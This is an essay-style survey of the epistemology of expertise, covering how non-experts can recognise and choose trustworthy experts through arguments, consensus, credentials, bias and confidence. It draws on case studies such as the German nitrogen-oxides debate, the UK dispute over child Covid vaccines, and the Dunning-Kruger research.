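The philosopher Michael Cholbi argues that nobody can make use of moral experts. He grants that such experts may exist and recognise one another, but he thinks experts don't need advice. In his view, the people who do need it can't tell who gives good advice, because they would need moral expertise to judge an adviser's reasons as well as her conclusions.

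If this were right, advice would be useless on every cognitive island, and Nguyen thinks it plainly isn't. He has had plenty of musical training, and he constantly asks other musicians which albums to buy or who the best voice teacher in town is. He traces the error to the assumption that competence is all or nothing, which the regress argument also depends on. Most people who want moral advice have some moral competence already, and even experts make mistakes that other experts can catch.

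In one of Nguyen's cases, a lecturer must decide at once whether to report a student for plagiarism. He and his friend Samantha almost always agree on moral questions once both have thought carefully, but he takes a month to reach the answer she reaches in moments. So he takes her suggestion and gives the student another chance. In another case, a man knows that he often misjudges what is racially offensive. His friend Jed has good judgement on the moral questions the man can assess himself. When Jed objects to his Day of the Dead costume for Halloween, the man doesn't see the problem, but he trusts Jed and wears a different costume.

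The man assumes that someone who judges well on other moral questions will also judge well about race. That is reasonable but far from certain, since people can be scrupulously honest and still fail to recognize racial insults.

If people recognise good judges by how often they agree with them, they seem unable to recognise anyone as a better judge than themselves, because every disagreement would count against that person. Nguyen answers that people can also notice how they came to agree. He describes a student whose academic advisor, Scott, keeps challenging his considered opinions with new arguments. The student usually concludes that Scott's arguments are better than his own, which gives him a reason to think Scott is the better judge.

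However, a persuasive fraud can produce the same experience, since people who join cults also come to find their old opinions naive. The student's experience is good evidence only if he can already tell a strong argument from an attractive one. It might help if Scott could state the general principle behind his advice, because the student could then apply it to cases he is already confident about. *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* (2018) similarly argues that moral experts need knowledge of moral theory to counsel non-experts.

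Cholbi still seems right about complete novices, and Nguyen concedes this. This may not matter much for morality, where almost everyone has some competence. It would matter more for macroeconomics, if that is an island, because many voters know nothing about the subject and want advice before an election.

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Collins and Evans describe the levels between novice and expert in more detail. They distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work competently, from what *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) calls interactional expertise, a mastery of the field's language without the ability to do the work. For example, a journalist who has covered medicine for twenty years may be able to question a surgeon closely without ever having operated. Below both, Collins and Evans place people who have read the specialist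 literature, then people who know some popular science, and finally people who know the sort of fact printed on a beer mat.

These distinctions support Aristotle's view that someone can judge medicine without practising it, and so count against P3 even where outsiders can't see any results. But people acquire interactional expertise by talking to specialists, and have to choose which ones. The patient who has read medical papers for a month may not know which papers specialists stopped believing years ago. He could ask a specialist, but on an island he might ask one from a mistaken school of thought and learn its errors.

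### How a flawed judge gets worse

If people on an island choose advisers using their own judgement, those with bad judgement will tend to choose bad advisers, who will make their judgement worse. Nguyen calls this a runaway personal echo chamber. Anyone is at risk if he relies on experts to check his views, uses those same views to choose the experts, and has no other way to discover his mistakes. One of Nguyen's examples is a man who admires "pick-up artists", instructors who teach men to get sex by lying to people and manipulating them. He takes them as his moral guides, and their approval makes him even more callous.

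*Echo chambers and epistemic bubbles* (Nguyen, 2020) defines an echo chamber as a social structure that actively excludes and discredits other relevant voices, so that its members come to distrust all outside sources. A runaway personal echo chamber differs in that it can form without anybody manipulating anyone, and around someone who conscientiously seeks second opinions. Lackey makes the related point that a woman raised among white supremacists may honestly conclude, on reflection, that she does better to believe the group than to think things out alone, because the group taught her the beliefs she is reflecting with.

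A toy model with invented numbers makes the process easier to follow. A learner on an island has to choose between a good teacher and a bad one. He picks the good teacher with probability *p*, which stands for his competence. The good teacher raises *p* by 0.1, and the bad teacher lowers it by 0.1. The expected change is:

0.1 × *p* − 0.1 × (1 − *p*) = 0.2*p* − 0.1

On average, the learner's competence rises by 0.04 if he starts at *p* = 0.7, falls by 0.04 if he starts at 0.3, and stays the same if he starts at 0.5.

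Because the learner uses his new level of competence to choose his next teacher, early gains and losses build on themselves. Suppose he keeps choosing until he always picks the good teacher or always picks the bad one. If he starts with a 0.7 chance of picking the good teacher, he has about a 91% chance of ending up always right, compared with about 9% if he starts at 0.3. Luck with the first teacher also matters, since one bad choice takes a learner from 0.7 to 0.6, where his chance of ending up always right is about 75%. In this model, a learner can start well short of expertise and still probably reach it, while someone only moderately worse at choosing teachers will probably lose the competence he had.

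The turning point is at 0.5 only because the two teachers have equally strong effects. If the bad teacher lowered *p* by just 0.05, anyone who started above one third could expect to improve. An outside check would make a bigger difference. Suppose the learner could see from a bad teacher's results that she was bad, and leave before she did any harm, as someone learning to throw axes roughly can. Then even the learner who starts at 0.3 would gain 0.03 on average and could never get worse.

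Nguyen calls runaway echo chambers "inevitable and inescapable", which seems too strong. Even in the toy model, some learners who start badly are lucky with their teachers and recover. Real people are also rarely equally bad at judging everything, which suggests a way out. Jed, for example, has racist views but sound judgement about honesty. He might choose an honest friend as his adviser and later hear from her that he is wrong about race, though he might not listen.

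A more drastic remedy would be for people to stop choosing whom to listen to and let everyone influence them equally. Nguyen discusses computer models in which the philosopher Bert Baumgaertner tested this. It worked only when the models assumed that more confident people were more likely to be right. Nguyen finds that assumption wildly implausible. Without it, the most entrenched beliefs spread.

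When outsiders can't check an expert's results, even people who judge fairly well may be unable to convince others that they have chosen the right expert. Nguyen argues that two people with very different moral views will pick different moral experts, so they can't settle a disagreement by asking one. Agreeing on who counts as an expert may not be enough either, since libertarians and progressives might accept the same list of qualified economists and still trust different people on it. He thinks no credential for moral expertise can be accepted by everyone while serious moral disagreement continues, although a community whose members already think alike could create one for its own use.

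## Signs of expertise a non-expert can read

The man with two doctors can't get a track record that would settle whether he should have an operation. He can still watch how each doctor handles the other's arguments, find out how many specialists agree with each, look up their qualifications and ask who pays them. These are the other four of Goldman's five kinds of evidence. If these signs work, they cast doubt on P2, which says a delegator can get good reason only by assessing the work or taking someone's word. Levy argues that they can't settle a lasting dispute for anyone who doesn't already have expertise or trust the right people.

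### How an expert argues

Suppose both doctors agree to discuss the case in front of the patient. On Goldman's account, the patient would have direct justification for believing the urologist's conclusion if he came to know that her premises were true and strongly supported it. This will rarely happen, since most of the premises take expertise to assess and the doctors will probably also disagree about what follows from them.

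Indirect justification is easier to get. The patient notices that the urologist rebuts whatever evidence the radiation oncologist offers, while the radiation oncologist can't rebut her evidence. He can't tell whether her rebuttals are correct, but one good explanation of the pattern is that she knows more about the subject, which would make her conclusion more likely to be true. Hardwig calls a layperson's trust blind because the layperson lacks the expert's reasons. Part of Goldman's reply is that a layperson, like this patient, can have his own reasons for thinking that the expert has good reasons.

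The urologist may just be better at debating. Goldman concedes that speed and fluency are weak signs, and he cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's warning that demeanour is especially untrustworthy where people can sell it at a high price. Levy goes further and expects a well-prepared debater to outshine a genuine expert every time, unless the expert also debates well. If Levy is right, a polished performance could even count slightly against the performer.

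Grundmann also doubts that this sign has much weight. A novice can count objections and replies, but a quack may produce as many as an expert, and picking out the good ones takes expertise the novice lacks. Grundmann raises the same problem for the suggestion that a novice can recognize real experts by their ability to teach their subject. Astrologers and phrenologists have trained many pupils, who went on to train others.

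Still, a novice can spot some faults without judging the medical claims. He can notice that a doctor answered a different question from the one he asked, or contradicted what she said ten minutes earlier. A fluent impostor will avoid most of these mistakes, so their absence shows little. But if a doctor keeps making them and can't explain them when asked, he has a reason to look elsewhere. Listening to experts argue is therefore probably better for ruling a candidate out than for choosing one.

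### How much a second opinion adds

The patient now sees a third doctor, who agrees with the urologist. Goldman uses likelihood ratios to work out how much this agreement should add to the patient's confidence. A likelihood ratio is the probability of some evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The patient should multiply his odds on the claim by that ratio when he learns the evidence.

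In an example with invented figures, the patient starts out 50% confident that surgery is better for him, which is odds of 1 to 1. The urologist is right about such claims 80% of the time, so she would endorse this one with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. The ratio of those probabilities is 4, so her endorsement raises the odds to 4 to 1 and his confidence to 80%.

For the third doctor, we need the probability that he agrees given that the urologist has already endorsed the claim. If H is the claim, and X and Y are the two doctors' endorsements of it, the combined ratio is:

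P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

The first bracket is the urologist's 4. The second depends on how the third doctor reached his opinion:

| Third doctor | Agrees if H is true | Agrees if H is false | Second bracket | Patient's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditionally independent, right 80% of the time | 80% | 20% | 4 | 94% |
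| Partly independent | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 86% |
| Pure follower | 100% | 100% | 1 | 80% |
| Follows the urologist 40% of the time, whatever the truth | 40% | 40% | 1 | 80% |

The pure follower's agreement adds no evidence, even though he is right exactly as often as the urologist, and a thousand such followers would add none either. Goldman calls people like those in the last two rows non-discriminating reflectors, because they are just as likely to agree with the first expert when she is wrong as when she is right.

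A small group can therefore outweigh a large one. Suppose three conditionally independent experts, each right 80% of the time, support a claim, while an equally reliable leader and a hundred people who repeat whatever he says oppose it. The three experts have a combined ratio of 64 and the leader and his followers have a ratio of 4, so the odds are 16 to 1 in favour of the three. Goldman says that if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, their number alone wouldn't incline him to think a novice should believe them.

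A novice can sometimes find out how independent an opinion is. If a third doctor agrees with a urologist about a biopsy, he might have studied it before hearing what anyone else thought, or he might have checked her reasons for problems she had missed and found none. Either way, he would have had a chance to disagree if she was wrong. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Alvin Goldman that people could assume opinions were independent until they had evidence otherwise. Goldman replied that two people in the same field have very often learned from the same third person, even if they have never influenced each other. For example, two urologists who trained under the same professor may share his mistakes.

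David Coady and Lackey have both objected to the independence condition, as Grundmann notes. One difficulty with discounting followers is that people usually choose whom to follow. Suppose one of two specialists is right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and a patient doesn't know which is which. If he hears a claim from one of them at random, his confidence in it should rise from 50% to 70%. He then learns that a nurse who picks the better specialist three times in four has chosen this one, and believes whatever that specialist says. The chance that this is the better specialist rises to 75%, and his confidence in the claim rises to 80%. The nurse knows nothing about the claim, but her choice is evidence about the specialist. Goldman's calculation is still correct, because it treats the first expert's reliability as already known, but a follower's agreement can be evidence when that reliability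 is unknown.

### Whether outsiders can judge a consensus

Levy agrees that a consensus of experts is good evidence, and that an outsider can often find out that one exists, but he thinks outsiders can't tell whether the experts are independent enough. Climate contrarians accept that most climate scientists disagree with them, and attribute this to groupthink. To answer them, a novice would need to know how much scientists should depend on one another, and good science involves a lot of dependence. Co-authors often can't repeat each other's work. A biologist relies on the theory of evolution without special expertise in it, and ignores whole lines of research because her colleagues have abandoned them. The right amount of deference also varies between fields, so Levy thinks only an expert can recognise it.

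A novice can't measure independence exactly, but he may not need to. Suppose that after the first expert endorses a claim, nine more endorse it one after another, each only partly independent, like the doctor in the second row of the table. Each multiplies the odds by 1.5, and together with the first they bring the odds to about 150 to 1. A contrarian who wants to explain away a broad consensus has to claim that almost nobody in the field would have spoken up if the evidence had pointed the other way. That does happen, and a novice may not be able to rule it out, but pointing out that scientists copy one another isn't enough to establish it.

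A novice who counts experts must already know who the experts are. Grundmann thinks this makes agreement circular as a basic test, because agreement among non-experts may be worthless. Sometimes, though, the agreement itself is evidence of expertise. Suppose three doctors who haven't spoken to one another each name the same rare disease out of a thousand possibilities. If they were guessing, they would all agree on that disease or any other only one time in a million. Either they can recognise the disease or they share some source of error, such as an old textbook. The patient doesn't have to know beforehand that any of them is reliable, only that they haven't conferred. The method is much weaker for yes/no questions, where three people guessing would all agree a quarter of the time.

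### Credentials

The patient can also look up where each doctor trained. Goldman treats a qualification as a kind of agreement, because established experts certify a trainee once she has mastered the methods they consider fundamental and believes what they take to be the field's basic facts. The value of a diploma as evidence of expertise therefore depends on how reliable the field is. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that the expertise of mental health professionals was very much in doubt, despite their many credentials.

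Credentials also go out of date. Grundmann's example is Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later denied that a virus causes AIDS. Anyone can look up citation counts, but researchers also cite papers for being controversial or for surveying a field. A journal that accepts a paper doesn't necessarily endorse its conclusion.

According to Levy, people who want to cast doubt on a science create their own institutions and prizes and recruit people with genuine qualifications, so they don't have to forge anything. One of their allies was Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. Levy also objects to relying on other experts to rate an expert, because people who can't agree on whom to trust are unlikely to agree on who should do the rating.

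Grundmann thinks laypeople can treat any member of the scientific community as at least a minimal expert and then side with the majority of scientists. Grundmann's reason is that laypeople probably know that science, when it works properly, admits only trained or talented people, excludes no position or method, rewards critical thinking, and makes its members compete openly. Laypeople should stop relying on a field's scientists in this way if they discover that the field has broken these standards, as Soviet biology did when it adopted Trofim Lysenko's theories.

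Most people, however, have only heard from teachers and newspapers that science works like this. A patient who relies on credentials is therefore still taking someone's word, so credentials don't refute P2. But he is better off than someone who relies on his brother-in-law, because he can see some of what the institution has produced and its members have reasons to expose one another's mistakes.

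### Interests and biases

Goldman thinks a novice with no other evidence is justified in putting more trust in an expert who has no reason to mislead than in one who does. He cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

This difference doesn't prove that money distorted the results, since companies may pay only for studies of drugs they expect to do well. Either way, the novice can discount a favourable result from a company's study, because such studies almost always come out favourable or neutral. An unfavourable result deserves more attention. Similarly, urologists tend to recommend surgery, so a patient should take particular notice if one advises against it.

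Unlike a credential, a motive for bias is sometimes obvious to a non-expert. A patient knows that surgeons earn their living by operating, so he can see a reason for caution without knowing medicine or relying on anyone's word. However, the lack of such a motive doesn't show that someone is competent. Outsiders also have difficulty seeing a bias that affects a whole field, for example when its members exaggerate their evidence to attract funding.

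Levy objects that each side in a lasting dispute accuses the other of bias. Oil companies gain from doubt about climate change, but many climate scientists depend on grants for their salaries, and all care about prestige. Defenders of climate science often reply that a scientist who overturned the consensus would become famous. Levy thinks this reply is weaker than it sounds, because gathering the evidence to overturn it would probably take years of work and the help of many laboratories, and a dissenter would struggle to get the time or the help. Interested parties can also hide their influence. The tobacco industry paid for research on real but very rare causes of lung cancer, and Levy thinks it takes expertise to see why this money corrupted science when government grants did not.

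An outsider can at least ask whether whoever funded the research would have lost money if the findings had been different. A cigarette manufacturer plainly loses money if cigarettes cause cancer. It is much less obvious that a grant agency loses money if the climate is stable, though a contrarian would say that its budget depends on alarm. This question won't convince the contrarian, but it gives someone who hasn't taken a side a reason to treat the two motives differently.

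### Criteria for citizens

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson turned signs like these into advice for voters in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011). Citizens can't assess the science behind many public policies. Anderson argues that this doesn't undermine the policies' democratic legitimacy as long as citizens can reliably work out what trustworthy experts agree on.

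Her criteria concern expertise, honesty, responsibility in argument, and consensus. Her hierarchy of expertise, as Levy summarises it, rises from people with a bachelor's degree to those with a master's, those with a doctorate, active researchers, and winners of major grants and awards. Grundmann draws on her work to list warning signs of dishonesty, including past fraud, misrepresenting opponents, selecting only favourable evidence and evading peer review. Experts show responsibility partly by answering rivals' arguments. Once a citizen knows which experts to count, they can check what most of those experts think.

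Anderson applies these criteria to human-caused global warming, and claims they are easy to use for anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web. But she reports that surveys show a gap between the scientific consensus and public opinion. According to Levy, she attributes such gaps mainly to influences that stop people from using the criteria, such as partisan division, rather than to the difficulty of the criteria themselves.

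Levy draws on the philosopher Alexander Guerrero's doubts about two of these signs. A convincing rebuttal may show only that a speaker knows the subject's vocabulary and is good at rhetoric. And one could reasonably think that incentives, financial or otherwise, play a similar role on both sides of a dispute. Neither doubt undermines the hierarchy or the consensus, though these are the parts for which citizens rely most on other people's word.

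### The German dispute over nitrogen oxides

Grundmann applies his own version of the test to a public dispute in Germany. EU law limits nitrogen oxides in the air to 40 micrograms per cubic metre, and in 2018 Germans were debating whether to ban diesel cars from cities that exceeded the limit. At the end of that year the German Society for Pneumology, which represents lung specialists, published a paper that drew on some 400 studies to argue that even levels below the limit harm elderly and ill people. Dieter Köhler, a lung specialist, wrote a reply that 113 others signed, most of them doctors. He argued that smokers inhale far higher concentrations and would die within months if the official view were right. He also accused the epidemiologists of mistaking correlation for causation.

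In January 2019 two professors, Köhler and the epidemiologist Heinz-Erich Wichmann, debated on a television talk show. Köhler was quick and his position fit common sense, while Wichmann argued awkwardly and cited one study after another. According to Grundmann, the audience was baffled, and Köhler came across as slightly more convincing.

Anyone who judged by the debate would therefore probably have chosen Köhler, and the title of professor would not have helped. But Grundmann points out that a quick look at Wikipedia would have distinguished the two. Wichmann was a well-known researcher who was still working on the effects of nitrogen oxides. Köhler directed a hospital and had written a textbook on lung medicine, but he had never done research on nitrogen oxides. Anderson's hierarchy would also put Wichmann first, since it ranks active researchers above others with the same degree. The overwhelming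 majority of scientific experts shared Wichmann's view.

The 113 signatures are weak evidence for Köhler, because people who sign someone else's letter may not have examined the question independently. A viewer might also have noticed that the society's paper was about elderly and ill people, so the average smoker's survival doesn't directly answer it.

Levy could object that the viewer must first decide which field is relevant. The viewer may not see why epidemiologists, who study disease in whole populations, should know more about lungs than a lung specialist. Levy makes a similar point about the physicist William Happer, who denies that humans are changing the climate. Climate science relies heavily on physicists, so being a physicist does not by itself make Happer an outsider. But in the German case the viewer could have avoided this question, because the society representing Köhler's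 own specialty disagreed with him.

The criteria therefore show fairly clearly whom to believe about whether low levels of nitrogen oxides are harmful. They don't settle whether German cities should have banned diesel cars, because that also depends on how much harm would justify keeping people from driving to work. This case is easier than many because the experts were not evenly divided.

### When official experts disagree

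Parents faced a more evenly balanced dispute in September 2021. The Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation, which advises the British government, declined to recommend Covid vaccines for healthy children aged 12 to 15. It judged the medical benefit too small, given uncertainty about a link to myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. The government authorised the vaccines anyway a few days later, partly because vaccination might prevent further disruption to schools. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did recommend them.

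Giubilini, Gur-Arie and Jamrozik (2023) argue in *Expertise, disagreement, and trust in vaccine science and policy* that Goldman's five kinds of evidence would hardly have helped a parent choose between the two bodies. Parents couldn't assess the technical arguments, and the experts on each side may have had similar credentials and records. A majority can form for bad reasons, especially when a subject is politically charged and dissent can damage a career, and it can also be wrong. Some countries introduced a dengue vaccine between 2015 and 2017 although a group of experts had warned of risks, and the harm those experts had predicted occurred.

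Giubilini and colleagues conclude that experts on matters of public interest need both greater knowledge and the public's trust to have authority. They advise experts to earn that trust by admitting uncertainty and disagreement, and by being open about the value judgements behind their recommendations.

Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, replies that they underrate consensus, since one that has survived years of independent testing and criticism is worth more than mere agreement. He also denies that authority requires public trust. In Greek myth, Cassandra's prophecies were right even though nobody believed them. He doubts, too, that openness would create much trust. When hackers released emails from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia, many readers mistook normal scientific practice for misconduct. A fraud can also imitate openness as easily as any other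 sign.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. By expert authority, Giubilini and colleagues mean the extent to which people trust an expert to provide reliable information. Watson means being better placed to know the truth, which an expert can be without anyone noticing. A parent choosing between two recommendations needs to know which source has authority in Watson's sense, because she can't tell from the public's trust in one body whether its advice is right. Giubilini and colleagues say they aren't trying to solve the problem of whom to trust when experts disagree.

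Watson isn't optimistic about the public either. He thinks credentials, track records and consensus statements are useful for choosing an accountant or a carpenter, but become less reliable as the stakes rise. When the relevant experts reasonably disagree, he thinks everyone should suspend judgement, but a parent who does so still has to decide whether to vaccinate her child this autumn. In other cases, he suggests that people check whether their trust is warranted by asking experts in neighbouring fields whom they already know and trust. A parent might ask her family doctor about the vaccine, for example. This seems sensible, but it is another recommendation, so P4 applies to it.

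A parent may be able to make some progress by asking what each body was trying to decide. The philosopher Lucie White argues in *Expertise, Values, Scientific Advice* that the main problem was a lack of clarity about which benefits should count, and for whom, rather than scientific disagreement. The British committee had said that it was judging mainly from a health perspective, while the government also considered schooling. A parent could have learned this from their public statements, without knowing anything about heart inflammation, and then asked herself how much another term of disrupted lessons would matter to her child. She still wouldn't have known how large the medical risk was, but she might have found that her decision depended on it less than the headlines suggested.

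### Trespassing and imitation

Levy compares novices who use these signs with experts who make judgements outside their own field, which philosophers call epistemic trespassing. For example, a virologist trespasses if he announces, on the basis of his own assessment, that the benefits of lockdowns outweigh their economic costs. Experts who do this are usually unreliable. Levy argues that novices are even less qualified, and that choosing between experts in a lasting dispute is itself a judgement about a field they don't know. He concludes that novices shouldn't rely on that judgement.

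A person can assess a witness without judging the question the witness is answering. In Goldman's example, a juror who hears two people describe a crime differently can find out whether each was at the scene and how well each can see, without having an opinion about who did it. A novice can likewise look up whether Köhler had published research on nitrogen oxides. But she would need to understand some glaciology to decide whether glaciologists defer to one another too much, so Levy's comparison seems fair there. Whether a novice can use a sign depends on how much of the field she must understand to read it.

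Levy's argument also relies heavily on imitators, and we can estimate how much they weaken a sign of expertise. Suppose 90% of real experts show a certain sign, but only 10% of pretenders do. The likelihood ratio is 9, so a novice who was 50% confident that someone is an expert should become 90% confident after seeing the sign. Now suppose one pretender in five is a skilled imitator, who shows the sign as often as an expert does. Then 26% of pretenders show it, the ratio falls to about 3.5, and the novice's confidence should rise only to about 78%. If all pretenders are skilled imitators, the ratio is 1 and seeing the sign should not change the novice's confidence.

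The lasting disputes Levy discusses are close to that last case, because cruder pretenders have dropped out and well-funded ones have had time to prepare. He accepts that the signs filter out some unreliable testimony, and that reminding people to check credentials or funding can help. So he doesn't show that the signs are useless to someone who finds a miracle cure online and wonders whether its inventor has any medical training.

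Some signs are harder to imitate than others. A company can hire a fluent speaker with a doctorate, but getting most of a field's researchers to agree with him would be much harder. Levy grants that skilled imitators may have fewer well-qualified supporters, and says they will blame this on gatekeeping by the mainstream. A novice can't disprove that, but he can ask whether they have any evidence of gatekeeping besides most experts' disagreement with them.

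The man with two doctors has a different problem, because both are qualified. Each has colleagues who agree, and each may favour the treatment their own specialty provides. The signs give him good reason to think neither is a quack, but little reason to prefer one to the other. He could look for a cancer specialist who performs neither treatment and so lacks the most obvious motive for bias, though he would still want to know whether this doctor had formed an opinion before hearing the other two.

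## How well non-experts choose advisers

Researchers have studied which signs non-experts actually use much less than which signs they could use. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023), in *Non experts*, write that there is still no systematic empirical account of how novices choose the experts they trust. They draw instead on the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier's review of how people judge messages in general. According to Mercier, people consider whether a speaker had access to the relevant information, has been right before, is in the majority and has a reason to be careful. They also weigh the speaker's arguments and compare the message with what they already believe.

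Much of this resembles Goldman's list. Comparing a message with one's own beliefs seems the least useful method for a novice, whose beliefs about the field are few or shaky. Yet people seem to rely on it heavily when they have little other information.

### Choosing the adviser who agrees

Alysandratos, Boukouras and colleagues (2023), in *'Identify the Expert'*, asked people to choose between two advisers and showed them only the advisers' answers. They recruited 600 people online, representative of England and Wales by age and sex, and asked them ten economics questions with two possible answers each. After answering each question, participants saw what two computerised advisers, labelled J and M, recommended. The "Expert" always gave the answer that more than 70% of the academic economists consulted had endorsed. The "Populist" always gave the most popular answer from an earlier group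 of 120 members of the public, which was right on four of the ten questions.

The participants knew how both advisers worked, but not which was which. They then picked one to answer the questions for them, earning £3.15 if they picked the Expert and £1.05 if they picked the Populist. Of the first 200 participants, only 32.5% picked the Expert, fewer than the 50% expected if they had chosen at random. The researchers had predicted that most would pick the Populist.

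A second group of 200 also learned how many questions they had answered correctly, which usually let them identify the Expert by counting, without knowing any economics. The Expert is always right, so a participant with four correct answers must have agreed with the Expert exactly four times. If she agreed with J four times and with M eight times, J is the Expert. Yet only 42% of this group picked the Expert, and the improvement was barely statistically significant. To test whether pride was the obstacle, the third group saw a stranger's answers and score instead of their own, and 34% picked the Expert.

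Most people chose the adviser who had agreed more often with the answers in front of them. Excluding ties, 85% of the first group did this, 63% of the second and 68% of the third.

Agreement with an adviser is useful evidence of expertise only for someone whose own answers are good. Suppose a participant can judge the two advisers only by the questions on which they differ, and she sides with J on four of these and with M on two. If she is usually right on 70% of such questions, the odds that J is the Expert are about 5.4 to 1 (7/3 squared). If she is usually right on only 30%, the odds are about 5.4 to 1 that M is the Expert. If she is guessing, the odds are even.

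On each of the six questions where the advisers differed, most participants got the answer wrong. They didn't realise this, and 46% were on average more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. On one question, average confidence was over 80%, although fewer than 30% of participants answered correctly.

The researchers also calculated whom each participant should have picked, given how confident they were in each answer. In the first group, only 57 of the 200 participants should have picked the Expert, slightly fewer than the 65 who did. These participants were so sure of their wrong answers that even careful reasoning from those answers would have led most of them to the Populist, so poor reasoning wasn't the main reason they did badly. The other two groups have less of an excuse, because they could have ignored their confidence and counted.

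However, the low figures partly reflect the experiment's design. The Populist gives the public's favourite answer, so most participants sided with him on every disputed question. In a field where the public is mostly right, the same habit would lead most people to the better adviser. Participants also couldn't see the advisers' credentials, track records or arguments. The experiment therefore suggests what people rely on when they see only opinions, as they often do on social media, but it doesn't show that they usually choose advisers worse than chance.

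Alysandratos and colleagues recommend that people who know little about a counterintuitive subject choose advisers they disagree with. This makes sense if the alternative is an adviser who repeats popular opinion. But outside the experiment, someone who disagrees with us about economics may be an economist or a crank, and we can't tell which from the disagreement alone.

### Whether it takes skill to recognise skill

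The participants who knew more economics chose much better. Those with eight or more correct answers picked the Expert at least 80% of the time, whereas most of those with fewer than six picked the Populist. This is roughly what Socrates' argument about doctors would predict.

In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, the psychologists Kruger and Dunning (1999) tested the idea more directly. They gave 84 Cornell University students a 20-question grammar test. A few weeks later, they brought back 17 students from the bottom quarter and 19 from the top quarter, gave each of them five other students' tests, and asked how many questions each test-taker had got right.

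The weaker students were worse at grading other students' tests. Their grades had an average correlation of 0.37 with the true scores, compared with 0.66 for the stronger students. They misjudged each test by about 3.5 marks out of 20, while the stronger students were off by about 1.8. Everyone then looked at their own test again and re-rated themselves. The stronger students raised their estimates of their own rank, having seen that others did worse than they had assumed. The weaker students didn't lower theirs, even though they had seen better work than their own.

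This could happen if people grade with their own answers as the key. A student who got nine questions right would then give a perfect test 9 out of 20, and would give 20 out of 20 to anyone who had made exactly the same mistakes as he had. A student who got 16 right would grade more accurately and could spot many of the mistakes made by weaker students, but she would still mark correct answers wrong on the four questions she had missed.

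Dunning calls this the "predicament of the flawed evaluator" and argues that people often fail to recognise high competence or genius in those around them. He and the psychologist Jeremy Cone have claimed that superior knowledge is the hardest kind to recognise. If so, a novice should find it easier to rule out an incompetent adviser than to pick the best of several good ones.

The grammar study supports this only modestly, because it involved 36 students and even the weaker ones had some idea who had done well. The students also saw answers without explanations, whereas an adviser can usually explain an answer, and people sometimes understand a solution they couldn't have found themselves. Still, the study supports a weaker version of P3, that less competent people are worse at assessing others' work but not helpless.

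### The dispute over the Dunning-Kruger effect

Kruger and Dunning are better known for the broader claim that the least skilled people overestimate themselves the most because they lack the skill to notice their own mistakes (the Dunning-Kruger effect). In one of their studies, 45 students took a logical reasoning test. Those in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average, better than about 12% of the group, but thought they were at the 62nd. Those in the top quarter scored at the 86th percentile and thought they were at the 68th.

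Critics argue that much of this pattern comes from how it is calculated. Economics from the Top Down (2022), a blog, objects that the chart behind the effect essentially plots test scores against themselves. A student's error is his guess minus his score, so sorting students by score partly sorts them by error. If every student guessed the 65th percentile, the bottom quarter, who average 12.5, would overestimate themselves by 52.5 points, and the top quarter, who average 87.5, would underestimate themselves by 22.5. The chart would look much like the real one, even though the weaker students were no worse at judging themselves than anybody else. Fortune (2023) similarly points out that percentile ranks exaggerate the bottom quarter's error, because students there average 12.5 by definition.

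Kruger and Dunning had anticipated part of this objection. They replied that if the objection were right, the top and bottom students should be wrong by similar amounts, but the bottom students' error was nearly four times as large. This reply doesn't work if people also tend to think they are above average, because in the example with identical guesses the bottom quarter's error is already more than twice the top quarter's.

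Their other reply is better. They gave 140 students ten logic puzzles, and those in the bottom quarter solved 0.3 on average but thought they had solved 5.5. Half the students then had a short lesson in how to solve such puzzles. Among the bottom quarter, those who had the lesson cut their estimate from 5.3 to 1.0, while those who didn't raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3. The statistical objection doesn't predict this difference. But the difference may show only that people can mark their own work once somebody has taught them how to solve the puzzles.

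UCLA Anderson Review mentions another objection, that people can define a vague skill, such as telling a funny joke, in whatever way suits them. The objection applies much less to logic and grammar.

The statistical criticism doesn't apply to the narrower finding about grading other people's tests. There, the researchers compared the grades a student gave with other students' true scores and didn't use the grader's own score. A practical problem also remains, because if strong and weak students guess almost the same rank for themselves, feeling competent is a poor guide to whether to rely on one's own judgement.

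### Confidence as a sign

A patient may prefer the doctor who sounds more certain. This can be reasonable, since people are often more confident when they have good reason to be. Dunning explains in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect* that people feel surer of answers that come to them quickly and of subjects that seem familiar, and that speed and familiarity are usually signs of accuracy. But they can also mislead, as when people who have recently seen a wrong answer reach it faster and feel surer of it.

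Following a rule consistently also makes people confident, even if the rule is wrong. When Dunning and a colleague reanalysed the logic puzzle results, they found 36 students who had each applied one rule to all ten puzzles. Twenty-eight had used the correct rule and solved every puzzle, though on average they thought they had solved 8.9. The other eight had used a wrong rule and solved none, but thought they had solved 8.3. Someone choosing between a student from each group could hardly have told them apart by their confidence, and neither student would have been bluffing. The same could be true of two doctors who each apply their specialty's usual reasoning to every patient.

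Equally able people also differ in confidence. In another study, men and women did equally well on a science quiz, but the women ranked themselves 17 percentile points lower than the men. Choosing the more confident of two equally able advisers would therefore tend to favour men.

People rely less on confidence once they learn that a confident person was wrong. *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) found that a mistake hurt witnesses' credibility more when they had been confident about it than when they had been hesitant. After a mistake, a hesitant witness could even seem more credible than a confident one.

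Most people choosing an adviser don't get to see how accurate the adviser has been. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap Talk and Credibility*, found that when feedback on accuracy was unavailable or cost money, confident advisers swayed people whether or not the advisers were accurate. People were also less interested in buying the record of an adviser who seemed confident, even though the record could have exposed a bad adviser.

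### Persuasive skill and expertise

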